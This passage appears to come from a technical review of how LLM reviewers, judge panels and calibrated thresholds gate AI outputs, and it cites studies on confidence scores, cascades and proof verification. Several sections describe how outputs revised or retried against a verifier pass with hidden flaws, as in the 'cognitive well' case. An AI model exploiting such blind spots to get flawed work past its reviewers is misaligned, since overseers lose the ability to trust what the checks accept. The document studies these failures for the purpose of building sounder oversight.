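A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each. A reviewer's score can be the probability of the token that carries its verdict, or an average over the tokens of a longer answer. This takes no extra model call, but a reviewer that reasons in writing has usually settled on a verdict before it reaches that token, so that token's probability tends to be close to 1. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reported that at least 99.4% of verdict probabilities were above 0.999 when the reviewer replied in a structured format. On three public tests, these probabilities had AUROCs of 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the median probability over 279 verdicts was 1.000. The probabilities are also often unavailable. As of March 2026, Anthropic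 did not provide them for Claude, and OpenAI hid them when its models were reasoning.

Qi and colleagues instead calculate a score from the reviewer's written reasoning. They tell the reviewer to split the output into claims and check each against a source document. A program then measures how many steps agree with the final verdict, how evenly the claims are divided, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. A small statistical model, fitted on labelled cases, turns these measures into a score. Its AUROC on the same three tests ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. In three of the factual checks that Indeed, the researchers' employer, runs on its own AI-written text, sending the least confident 18–23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71–88% of the errors. The method did worse than guessing on a check for overpromising, where there is less evidence to compare.

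A *separate judging call* is a new request for a model to estimate how likely a finished output is to be right. This in effect adds another reviewer, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest it works better than asking for the estimate in the reply that contains the work. A variant called *P(True)* asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared P(True), stated confidence and agreement among repeated runs on 50 difficult science questions. None was reliable enough for deciding which answers to accept, and the sample was too small to rank the three methods.

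### Agreement among runs and among models

If seven of ten runs of a reviewer approve an output, the approval gets a score of 0.7. Ding tested this kind of score on 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run of the experiment. The majority answer was usually more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content on only 56% of the questions tested. In a smaller test on newer Claude models, 36% of Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

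Studies have not settled whether agreement is better than a stated score. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two on 842 questions. Agreement among ten answers had twice the calibration error of the stated score (0.068 against 0.033) but also twice the resolution. Meyer and colleagues found that agreement with three further answers had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those of the stated score. Three answers allow only four levels of agreement, which may explain part of the difference. The small Qwen models were also unusually poor at stating their confidence.

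Even complete agreement can be fragile. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 factual questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Running a reviewer repeatedly with the same prompt can't reveal this weakness, because every run uses the same context.

Measuring confidence by agreement among different models avoids some of the errors particular to one model, but not the errors they share. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models each solve a problem without seeing the others' work. The confidence score was the share of models that gave the same answer. The system then used the most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the candidates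 and 30.0% for a single model scoring them.

This score can't detect a wrong answer that every model gives. For *M* models, Liu calculates the probability of this as

P(all *M* give the same wrong answer) = *s*ᴹ × E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ],

where *p* is a model's chance of solving a particular problem and *s* is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer. The measured rate was zero on the 30 competition problems, 3% on graduate science questions, and 14% on a general exam with ten options per question. On a panel that approves or rejects, all mistaken reviewers cast the same vote, so *s* is 1 and the formula reduces to the average of *V*ᵗ from the previous section.

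### A probe on internal activity

A model's internal activity at each token is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted on cases where the right answer is known. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a reviewer had picked the better of two answers. The training data came from a collection of about 23,000 pairs. The table gives the calibration error for one reviewer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

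| Test | Probe | Stated score | Agreement of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness questions like those in training | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.208 |
| JudgeBench, a hard collection not used in training | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.243 |
| RewardBench, an easier collection not used in training | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.052 |

The probe also needed only about a tenth as much computation as ten runs. Its confidence scores were too low on the easy collection, where the reviewer was usually right and a model's usual overconfidence did little harm.

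Probes may do better than stated scores because the two draw on different internal signals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the pattern of activity that tracks accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind the stated score. According to *When Words Fall Short* (2026), trained estimators can clearly beat stated confidence, and some earlier comparisons disagreed partly because their estimators had overfitted to quirks of the training data.

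A probe may also learn only which questions look hard. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its answers would vary. In nine of 11 tests of factual recall, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. A probe that detects only hard-looking questions would be little use for choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide.

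### How much work a gate can automate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared most of these scores as gates. Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters, answered 81% of 10,705 questions correctly. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For each score, the researchers found the threshold at which the accepted answers reached a target accuracy, then measured coverage, the share of answers accepted.

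The tests also included scores from two other sources. One was a text classifier trained on questions and answers without access to the model's internal activity. The other was a "typed-decision" model, which returns a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of writing text. The table's last three columns give coverage.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | At 90% accuracy | At 95% accuracy | At 95%, new datasets |
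|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Separate judging call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

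The three best-calibrated scores automated almost none of the work at 95% accuracy. The probe had three times their calibration error but automated 62.1%. Rescaling the probe's scores on labelled answers cut its calibration error to 0.006 without changing how they ranked the answers. The stated score took only eight values over all the answers, and the judging call's score took 13. With the probe as the gate, 43% of the answers left for people to review would have been wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

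The gate worked less well on six other question sets, where Gemma got 65% right. The probe's coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even though the researchers chose a new threshold using those same answers. None of these thresholds guarantees a limit on future errors.

The study provides little evidence about strong reviewers because the stated scores and the judging calls came from the same small model that wrote the answers, and the larger models in *ConfidenceBench* were much better at stating their confidence. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judging call did about as well as the probe. The study left out agreement among repeated runs because of its cost. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both researchers, paid for the work.

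### Finding an error is not repairing it

A gate can find a wrong output, but something else has to put it right. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, therefore separates ranking answers, withholding doubtful ones and improving them. Suppose a gate replaces a share *g* of outputs, and a share *e* of those were wrong. If the replacement repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, then

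change in accuracy = *g* × (*er* − (1 − *e*)*h*).

Suppose the gate replaces 10% of outputs, and 80% of those are wrong. If the replacements repair a quarter of the wrong outputs and spoil half of the right ones, accuracy rises by one percentage point. If they repair only a tenth of the wrong outputs, accuracy falls by 0.2 points, even though the gate is just as good at finding errors.

Sethi first tested a small Qwen model in a text game about moving objects around a house. A gate prompted the model again for each action with three rewordings, and sampled a new action if fewer than half of the replies matched the original. Over 30 tasks, the agreement scores separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.990, but the model succeeded on the same 11 tasks with and without the gate. In a longer test of 90 attempts, it succeeded on the same 33 either way, and the gated version made 4.32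 times as many model calls.

A second experiment used a larger DeepSeek model, with 60 school mathematics problems and 60 house tasks. The three methods with gates replaced none of the mathematics answers. On the house tasks, they replaced 1.3–4.3% of actions and rescued three tasks between them. Methods that sampled several actions and took a vote, without a gate, rescued five tasks, including those three. The best of these raised the success rate from 86.7% to 93.3%, so most of the improvement did not require a gate.

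The gates made too few repairs to show that gated repair fails. The model also got only four of the 60 mathematics problems wrong, and a statistically significant improvement would have required six repairs. Sethi recommends reporting how many errors the model made before any gate acted and how often the gate fired.

Escalation can fail in the same way if the stronger model isn't better at the cases it receives. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement science questions from cheaper models to GPT-4.1. The system got at most 36% right, compared with 40% for the mid-sized model alone and 33% for GPT-4.1 alone.

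### Asking for evidence instead of confidence

A gate can also require a reviewer to prove its objection. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared this approach with letting the reviewer overrule a model without proof. In each task, the model had to choose, from seven policies, the one that was best for everyone among those that satisfied a fixed rule protecting one group. A reviewer then recommended a policy. Under *broad override*, the recommendation always took effect. Under the *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer's record correctly showed that the original choice broke the rule and the replacement did not. A program checked the record against the task data. Ali applied both approaches to the same reviews, so any difference in results came from how much authority the reviewer had.

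In the first test, only one policy satisfied the rule. Two open models each reviewed 96 correct and 96 rule-breaking choices. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate prevented eight harmful changes and blocked two useful repairs. With Mistral, it prevented five harmful changes and blocked no useful repairs.

In a harder test, several policies satisfied the rule but only one was best. With broad override, each reviewer spoiled 85 of 96 correct choices. The gate prevented all of these errors and had no net effect on how often the reviewers turned a rule-breaking choice into the best one. But it also stops reviewers from improving a choice that is allowed but not the best, and it blocked two such improvements by Qwen and six by Mistral. The loss was much larger when the task was to choose among public projects, where the gate reduced the number of best choices by 49 out of 96 for Qwen and 84 out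 of 96 for Mistral. Whether the gate helps overall therefore depends on how many of the original choices are already right.

Letting reviewers keep or escalate a choice was not a reliable substitute. In this test, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases.

The models were small and chose from short tables, and a program could always check the facts. Ali suggests evidence gates for rules that a program can check, such as budget limits and permissions, and broader authority where the goal depends on judgment and the reviewers are good at improving acceptable work. In the shop case, such a gate could have let the fifth reviewer's objection block the fix despite four approvals. But if somebody had written a mistaken page count into the check, the gate would have enforced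 that too.

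## Setting the threshold and the panel size from labelled examples

When no program can determine whether an output is right, the system has to act on the panel's votes or scores. Measuring how many errors a given threshold lets through requires a set of cases with known right answers, called the *calibration set*. For the shop, this might be 500 past fixes that developers have since tested thoroughly.

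### From labelled cases to a threshold

The developers collect labelled cases at random from the kind of work the panel will review. They run the whole panel on each case, exactly as it will run in use, and record the panel's score and whether the output was right. For each possible threshold, they calculate the coverage and the accepted-error rate, and plot one against the other. They then choose the threshold that gives the most coverage at a tolerable error rate, and test it on fresh labelled cases.

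Suppose the 500 fixes give the results below, and the system sends everything under the threshold to a developer.

| Score needed | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Observed accepted-error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 40% | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60% | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 80% | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
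| None | 500 | 100% | 50 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

Somebody who can tolerate 5% errors might pick 0.70. But the 400 accepted fixes are only a sample, and the true rate could be higher than 5%. The last column allows for this with the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*. For *w* errors among *m* accepted cases, it is the error rate *R* that solves

P(*w* or fewer errors in *m* cases, if the true rate is *R*) = 0.05.

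Four errors in 200 cases is an observed rate of 2%, but the true rate could be about 4.5%, since a rate that high would produce four or fewer errors 5% of the time. With no errors in *m* accepted cases, the upper bound on the true rate is roughly 3 / *m*, so 300 accepted cases without an error still allow a rate of about 1%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the developers would need about 3,000 accepted cases without an error.

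By this standard, only the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 keep errors under 5%, so the best coverage is 40%. With 5,000 labelled cases in the same proportions, the bound at 0.80 would drop to 3.6%, and the shop could have 60% coverage.

### Why trying many thresholds spoils the bound

The 95% confidence applies to a single threshold that the developers chose before seeing the results. If they test 20 thresholds on separate cases, and each has a true error rate just over the limit, each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Thresholds tested on the same cases tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that figure, but it can still be well above 5%. Choosing the passing threshold with the most coverage then favours thresholds that passed by luck.

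A test on fresh cases restores the bound, but it uses up labels. The *Bonferroni correction* lets the developers choose a threshold and test it on the same cases by making each test stricter. With 20 thresholds, each would have to pass at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%.

*Fixed-sequence testing* is usually less conservative. The developers list the thresholds in advance from strictest to most lenient, test them in that order at the full 95% confidence level, and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance however long the list is. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass, 0.80 fails with a bound of 5.2%, and the shop uses 0.90. The first threshold on the list must accept at least 59 cases, because with fewer the bound can't fall below 5% even if there are no errors.

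### A cascade from cheap judges to strong ones

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies fixed-sequence testing to models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The user sets a tolerable rate of disagreement, α, and a probability, δ, that the calibration set is misleading. If calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen threshold satisfies

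P(the judge agrees with people, given that it decides the case) ≥ 1 − α.

The confidence score comes from *simulated annotators*. The judge model uses a few choices made by one human annotator to predict what that person would choose in the current case. It repeats this for up to five annotators, and the score is the average probability of the favoured answer.

A cheap model judges each case first, and a stronger one takes over only if the first isn't confident enough. The researchers calibrate each later judge on the labelled cases that the earlier ones left undecided. With three judges, each gets a third of δ. The disagreement rate for the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it is at most α if every judge's rate is.

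Jung and colleagues ran a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 random splits, with 500 calibration cases and a δ of 10%. When the target was 90% agreement on pairs of summaries, the cascade met it in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold set from the observed disagreement rate and no confidence bound, had two points more coverage but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. Coverage fell from 77.9% of summary pairs to 28.9% as the target rose from 80% to 95% agreement.

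On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to decide every case. The cascade met an 80% agreement target while deciding 79.1% of cases, and GPT-4 made only 11.9% of those decisions. However, each judge had to imitate five annotators, which raised the cost. At an 85% target, the calls to OpenAI's models cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. Simulating one annotator instead of five reduced this to about two thirds of the cost of asking GPT-4 once per case, and the share of cases decided fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

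The method works best when higher confidence means less disagreement. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that GPT-4's agreement with people sometimes falls as its confidence rises, and they train a separate model to rank the cases better. They treat a good ranking as a condition of the guarantee, but the argument about the first lenient threshold holds without one, as long as the list of thresholds is fixed in advance. A poor ranking mainly reduces coverage, because a single stretch of high disagreement ends the search.

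The ranking gets worse when the judge has more answers to choose from. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared agreement at 20 confidence thresholds. When a large Qwen model chose the best summary, 14% of threshold pairs were in the wrong order with five candidates and 34% with 20. To fix this, they draw up a shortlist that contains people's favourite with probability 1 − α, then pick from it with an error rate of at most ε. Agreement is then at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% if α and ε are both 10%, provided that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often when the judge is confident.

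### A guarantee on average

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, get more coverage from a weaker guarantee. The error rate is meant to stay below α on average over all the calibration sets that somebody might have drawn, so a particular set may give a threshold that is too lenient. The assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration and future cases together would not change any probabilities. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and its averaged preference supplies the score. The method then takes the most lenient threshold for which

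errors − α × accepted cases ≤ −1.

With an α of 10% and 200 accepted cases, this rule tolerates 19 errors. A Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence would tolerate 12.

In most of the tests, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for a 10% target, so individual calibration sets must often have led to error rates above 10%. With one specialised judge, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although some of that spread comes from chance in the test cases.

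The proof also has a gap, because it treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even though the threshold depends only on the calibration cases. For example, a judge might be wrong 25% of the time and have random confidence scores. In 5.6% of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts would all be right by chance, which is enough to satisfy the rule at 10%. Whenever a calibration set lets this judge decide new cases, it would still get 25% of them wrong on average. The rule therefore also needs scores that separate right verdicts from wrong ones, as the scores in the experiments did to a useful degree.

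Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with *Trust or Escalate* on one set of chatbot answers. SCOPE covered 25–54% of cases, and the older method covered 17–23%. Their version of the older method used a confidence score with only three possible values, whereas the original averages probabilities, so some of the difference comes from the score and some from the stricter guarantee.

### Looking for evidence before giving up

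A system can also gather evidence before it sends a case to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), models judge whether answers to factual questions are right. If the judge isn't confident enough, the system searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. It uses the new verdict if the judge's confidence meets a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

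On questions that need facts from several sources, with a 20% error target, a small Qwen judge covered 5% of cases without web search and 74% with it. The web pages account for only part of the gain, because coverage was already 57% when the researchers ran the search prompt without any results.

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds with 95% confidence for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, if the cases are independent draws from one source. But the researchers chose the pair by searching up to a million combinations on the same 1,000 calibration cases, so this guarantee doesn't cover the pair they chose. A Bonferroni correction for the search restores the guarantee, but it cut coverage of trivia questions at a 10% error target from 63% to 1%. The correction is far too cautious here because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. Without it, the observed error rates still stayed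 within their targets on average.

The table gives coverage at a 10% error target for all three methods. The tasks and judges differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Final judge | Task | How the target holds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | GPT-4 Turbo | Preferred summary | For 90% of calibration sets | 55.7% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | GPT-4 Turbo | Preferred chatbot answer | For 90% of calibration sets | 48.1% |
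| *SCOPE* | Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred chatbot answer | On average, if the score is informative | 58.3% |
| *SCOPE* | Qwen2.5 7B | Preferred answer, hard reasoning questions | On average, if the score is informative | 2.3% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Qwen3 8B | Trivia answers | For 95% of sets, after correction | 1% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Qwen3 8B | Trivia answers | Measured only | 63% |

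### Agreement with labels is not correctness

All these methods limit disagreement with the labels, and the labels can be wrong. For summaries and chatbot answers, a label records what people preferred, which may be the more fluent answer rather than the more accurate one. For the factual questions, a small Qwen model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. When Badshah and colleagues required an exact match with the reference instead, coverage for one judge on one set of questions fell from 56% to zero at a 15% error target, even though the judge's verdicts did not change.

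Random labelling mistakes make a threshold stricter. If 5% of labels are wrong, about 5% of the judge's correct verdicts look like errors, which is about half of what a 10% error target allows. In the SCOPE experiments, flipping 5% of the calibration labels cut the Llama judge's coverage on one test from 54.8% to 14.7%, and flipping 10% cut it to 2.2%.

Mistakes that the labellers share with the panel have the opposite effect, making the panel look more reliable than it is. If the shop's developers had tested old fixes only with 43 products, they would have labelled the add-one fix as correct. The panel's approvals of such fixes would then count as successes, and the bound could look excellent while shops with 40 products kept getting an empty page. A calibration set needs a check like Farrag's search for hidden defects, which found 79 in programs labelled correct.

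### How many reviewers the labels can support

The number of labelled cases also limits the useful panel size. With *K* yes-or-no reviewers there are 2ᴷ patterns of votes, which is 32 for five reviewers, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. The most flexible way to combine votes is a table of how often the output was right for each pattern. With 200 labelled cases and seven reviewers, a pattern gets fewer than two cases on average, and some patterns never appear. A weighted vote needs only about eight numbers, but it can't represent cases where one reviewer's objection matters only when another reviewer approves.

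*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the two approaches with seven judge models on four collections of human-labelled cases, using between 20 and 800 cases to fit each rule. Simple aggregation predicted the labels with a lower mean squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons. In 11 of them, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2324 against 0.2331 on one set of chatbot comparisons.

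The researchers also used held-out cases to choose how many judges each table should include. With the most labels, they chose, on average, between 2.5 and 4.1 of the seven available judges. Beyond that, the extra patterns usually reduced accuracy more than the extra votes raised it.

Tables were more accurate when votes interacted and there were enough labels. In an artificial test, the right answer depended on a combination of six votes that no single vote revealed. With only 16 labelled cases, 77% of new cases had a vote pattern that was missing from the table, and the table's squared error was 0.224. With 512 labelled cases, no new case had a missing pattern, and with enough labels the error fell to 0.061. The real collections showed little sign of such interactions.

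Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing the labels about 1:2:1 between ordering the reviewers, fitting the rules that combine their votes, and choosing among the fitted rules. With 400 labels, this gives 100, 200 and 100. Their procedure is designed to predict well on average and doesn't bound the accepted-error rate, so a team that needs a bound must set aside more cases for the final test.

### Panels that grow only while a case is undecided

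A panel of fixed size uses as many votes on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed in the 1940s, avoids this by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the reviewers in the earlier worked example make independent errors, each approval multiplies the odds that the output is right by three, and each rejection divides them by seven.

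The evidence starts at 1. For a false acceptance rate near 1% and a false rejection rate near 5%, Wald's formulas give an upper limit of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 and a lower limit of 0.05 / 0.99, about 0.05. The panel accepts after five straight approvals, which take the evidence to 243, and rejects after two straight rejections, which take it to 1/49. With these reviewers, 59% of right outputs are accepted after five votes, and 49% of wrong ones are rejected after two. The rest need more votes, and go to a person if the panel reaches a maximum size before the evidence reaches either limit.

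A stricter version rejects at the first failed check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study this kind of rule in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a person questions a model about a claim too hard to verify at once. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most *q*, and the reviewer tolerates a probability *d* of ever accepting a false claim. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q*, and the reviewer accepts when it reaches 1/*d*. With *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.01, the evidence doubles with each passed check and must reach 100. Six checks give 64 and seven give 128, so the reviewer needs seven.

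For a false claim, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so its expected value never rises. A quantity that starts at 1, can't be negative and doesn't rise on average has a probability of at most *d* of ever reaching 1/*d*. This holds even if the reviewer chooses each check based on earlier answers. But right claims also have to pass every check. If they pass each one 95% of the time, only about 70% pass all seven in a series of seven checks.

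The bound *q* must hold at every step, even after the claim has passed several checks. Some tests, such as *Freivalds' check*, meet this condition by design. Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of a claimed matrix product by a fresh random vector in every round, so a wrong product fails each round with probability at least one half. Reviewers with shared errors don't meet the condition. In the earlier blind-spot example, one reviewer passes 30% of wrong outputs, a second passes 71% of the wrong outputs that the first passed, and later reviewers pass an even larger share of those that remain. Requiring four approvals therefore lets through 20% of wrong outputs, rather than the 0.8% calculated from *q* = 0.3, and requiring more approvals would never bring the rate down to 1%.

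Zhang and colleagues accept a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever strategy the model under review uses. They require this even if the checker's average accuracy is good. In their simulations with a second model as the checker, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

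Developers can use labelled cases to avoid assuming that reviewers make errors independently. Jung and colleagues measure each later judge on the cases that earlier judges left undecided, so their bound accounts for shared errors. For a panel that stops early, developers can likewise run all the reviewers on the calibration set, apply the stopping rule to the recorded votes, and count the wrong outputs that it accepts. A companion paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, covers which judge to call next and when to stop.

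### What breaks a calibrated threshold

An error bound set from labelled cases applies only to future cases of the same kind. Badshah and colleagues set a threshold on one benchmark, with a target error rate of 10%, and used it on another. A Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters, calibrated on an easy benchmark, got 20.3% of its accepted verdicts wrong on harder chatbot comparisons. When it was calibrated on the harder comparisons and used on the easy benchmark, the error rate was only 3.8%, but coverage fell from 98% to 71%. A panel that moves from reviewing small fixes to reviewing large redesigns could likewise double its error rate without its scores showing the increase.

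If a new generator makes more errors, a larger share of the accepted outputs will be wrong even if the reviewers perform exactly as before. But when Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots' answers and tested on those of other chatbots, the cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. Both groups of chatbots came from the same public site, so the questions were similar.

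Replacing a reviewer changes the scores, so a threshold of 0.90 set for the old model may mean something quite different for the new one. A company may also update the model behind a service without much notice. Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change of task, generator or judge. Changes in the evidence mattered less in their tests. Three months after calibration, the same searches returned largely different pages, but the error rates stayed within their targets.

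Optimising outputs to pass the panel is harder to guard against, because it selects for errors that the panel misses. Retrying a hard task until an output passes does this, and training a generator on the panel's verdicts can have a similar effect, since it rewards whatever the reviewers approve. A calibration set of first attempts contains few of these errors, so the labelled cases should come from the whole process, including any retries or training.

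Even then, somebody should keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs. If 300 sampled outputs in a row are right, the accepted-error rate over that period was probably below 1%. If errors turn up more often than the original bound allows, somebody should reset the threshold using a new calibration set.

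## Checking mathematical proofs

A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, and proof-checking software can find that step only if somebody has written the proof in a formal language. Labelled examples are also hard to get, because a mathematician has to read each proof. Researchers have therefore put a lot of work into getting models to check proofs, and some of their methods are effectively blind panels, though they don't use that name.

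### Five passes in a row

The rule that an olympiad proof must pass review five times comes from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They worked on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest with six problems that require full proofs. One general-purpose model plays every role:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour, and for an honest partial result if the model can't finish.
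2. The model reviews and improves its solution. This gives it more room to think, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning on one call, too few for a typical olympiad problem.
3. The model, now prompted as a verifier, goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support.
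4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes false complaints.
5. The model revises the solution to answer the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and gives up if serious faults persist.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. In an earlier test without the pipeline, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and submitted the one it judged best to human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

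Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression was that it seldom missed a critical error and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. The gain can't be attributed to the five passes alone, because the pipeline also improved and revised its solutions, while the baseline only chose among finished ones.

### What human graders found

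Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts mark the pipeline's proofs on 60 other problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. The pipeline scored 69.5% on the 30 basic problems, compared with 55.2% for Gemini alone, and 24.8% on the 30 advanced problems, compared with 17.6%. It hardly helped on the 18 advanced problems that were newly written, scoring 17.5% compared with 15.9% for Gemini alone.

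Yet it had accepted a solution to 28 of the 30 advanced problems. Each problem was worth seven points, so its score of 24.8% is 52 points out of 210, enough for at most eight solutions with six or seven points. At least 20 of the 28 accepted solutions (over 70%) were therefore seriously flawed or incomplete, even though each had passed the check five times.

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, found one reason. In their own run, the pipeline accepted a solution that was explicitly incomplete but claimed to have proved two partial results. They ran the verifier on this solution another 20 times, and it passed six times. When they deleted the statement that it was incomplete, it never passed. The verifier had apparently checked whether the partial results were true, but not whether they solved the problem.

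A solution that has a 30% chance of passing each check will pass five in a row about once in 400 tries. But Luong and colleagues ran the pipeline up to 100 times per problem, stopping when a run returned a solution. If each run produced one such solution, the chance that at least one would pass all five checks over 100 runs is about 22%.

These models are now far behind newer ones. An automatic grader gave Dang and colleagues' pipeline, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a score of 87.6% on the same 30 advanced problems, at a cost of about $9 per problem. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. But the procedure is still risky with a stronger model, because it lets the author of a proof revise it until the verifier finds no more errors.

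### Revising against a verifier

In a one-off blind check, the author finishes the proof before seeing any verdict, whereas in the pipeline the author reads every bug report and revises the proof. These revisions remove the faults the verifier detects but leave the rest, so the proof becomes more likely to pass even if it still contains errors.

In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong proofs, 90 have an obvious fault, which each check catches 80% of the time, and ten have only a subtle one, which each check catches 10% of the time. If a proof must pass five independent checks, about six of the 100 get through, nearly all with subtle faults. Suppose the generator then revises the 90 with obvious faults, correcting 30 and covering the gap in the other 60 with an argument that only looks sound. There are now 70 wrong proofs, all with subtle faults, and about 41 of them pass. Revision has produced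 30 correct proofs, but it has also raised the number of wrong proofs accepted from about six to about 41.

Dang and colleagues call this trap a *cognitive well*. When a proof stalls, they extract its doubtful claims and give each one, with its negation, to fresh model calls that don't see the proof. If a call proves the negation, that is evidence that the generator should abandon its approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 55% with this stage and 34.3% without it, even though the version without it could use as many tokens as the full pipeline used on its hardest problem.

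Whether hiding the proof causes the improvement is less clear. In a direct test on 73 claims, the grader accepted the model's answers on 41.1% when the model saw only the claim, and on 34.2% when it also saw the original problem and earlier attempts at it. Twenty claims passed only in isolation and 15 passed only with the extra material, so the difference could easily be chance.

Dang and colleagues also found that a strict version of their grader worked better in their pipeline than a version whose grades matched human grades far more often. They compared the two on 1,000 marked proofs, counting six or seven points as a pass. The strict version passed 17.2% of bad proofs and rejected 26.1% of good ones. The other version, which also saw three earlier attempts at the problem, passed 26.9% of bad proofs and rejected 8.8% of good ones. In the pipeline, a wrong rejection only adds another round,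 while a wrong acceptance can end the search.

### Labels from repeated checks

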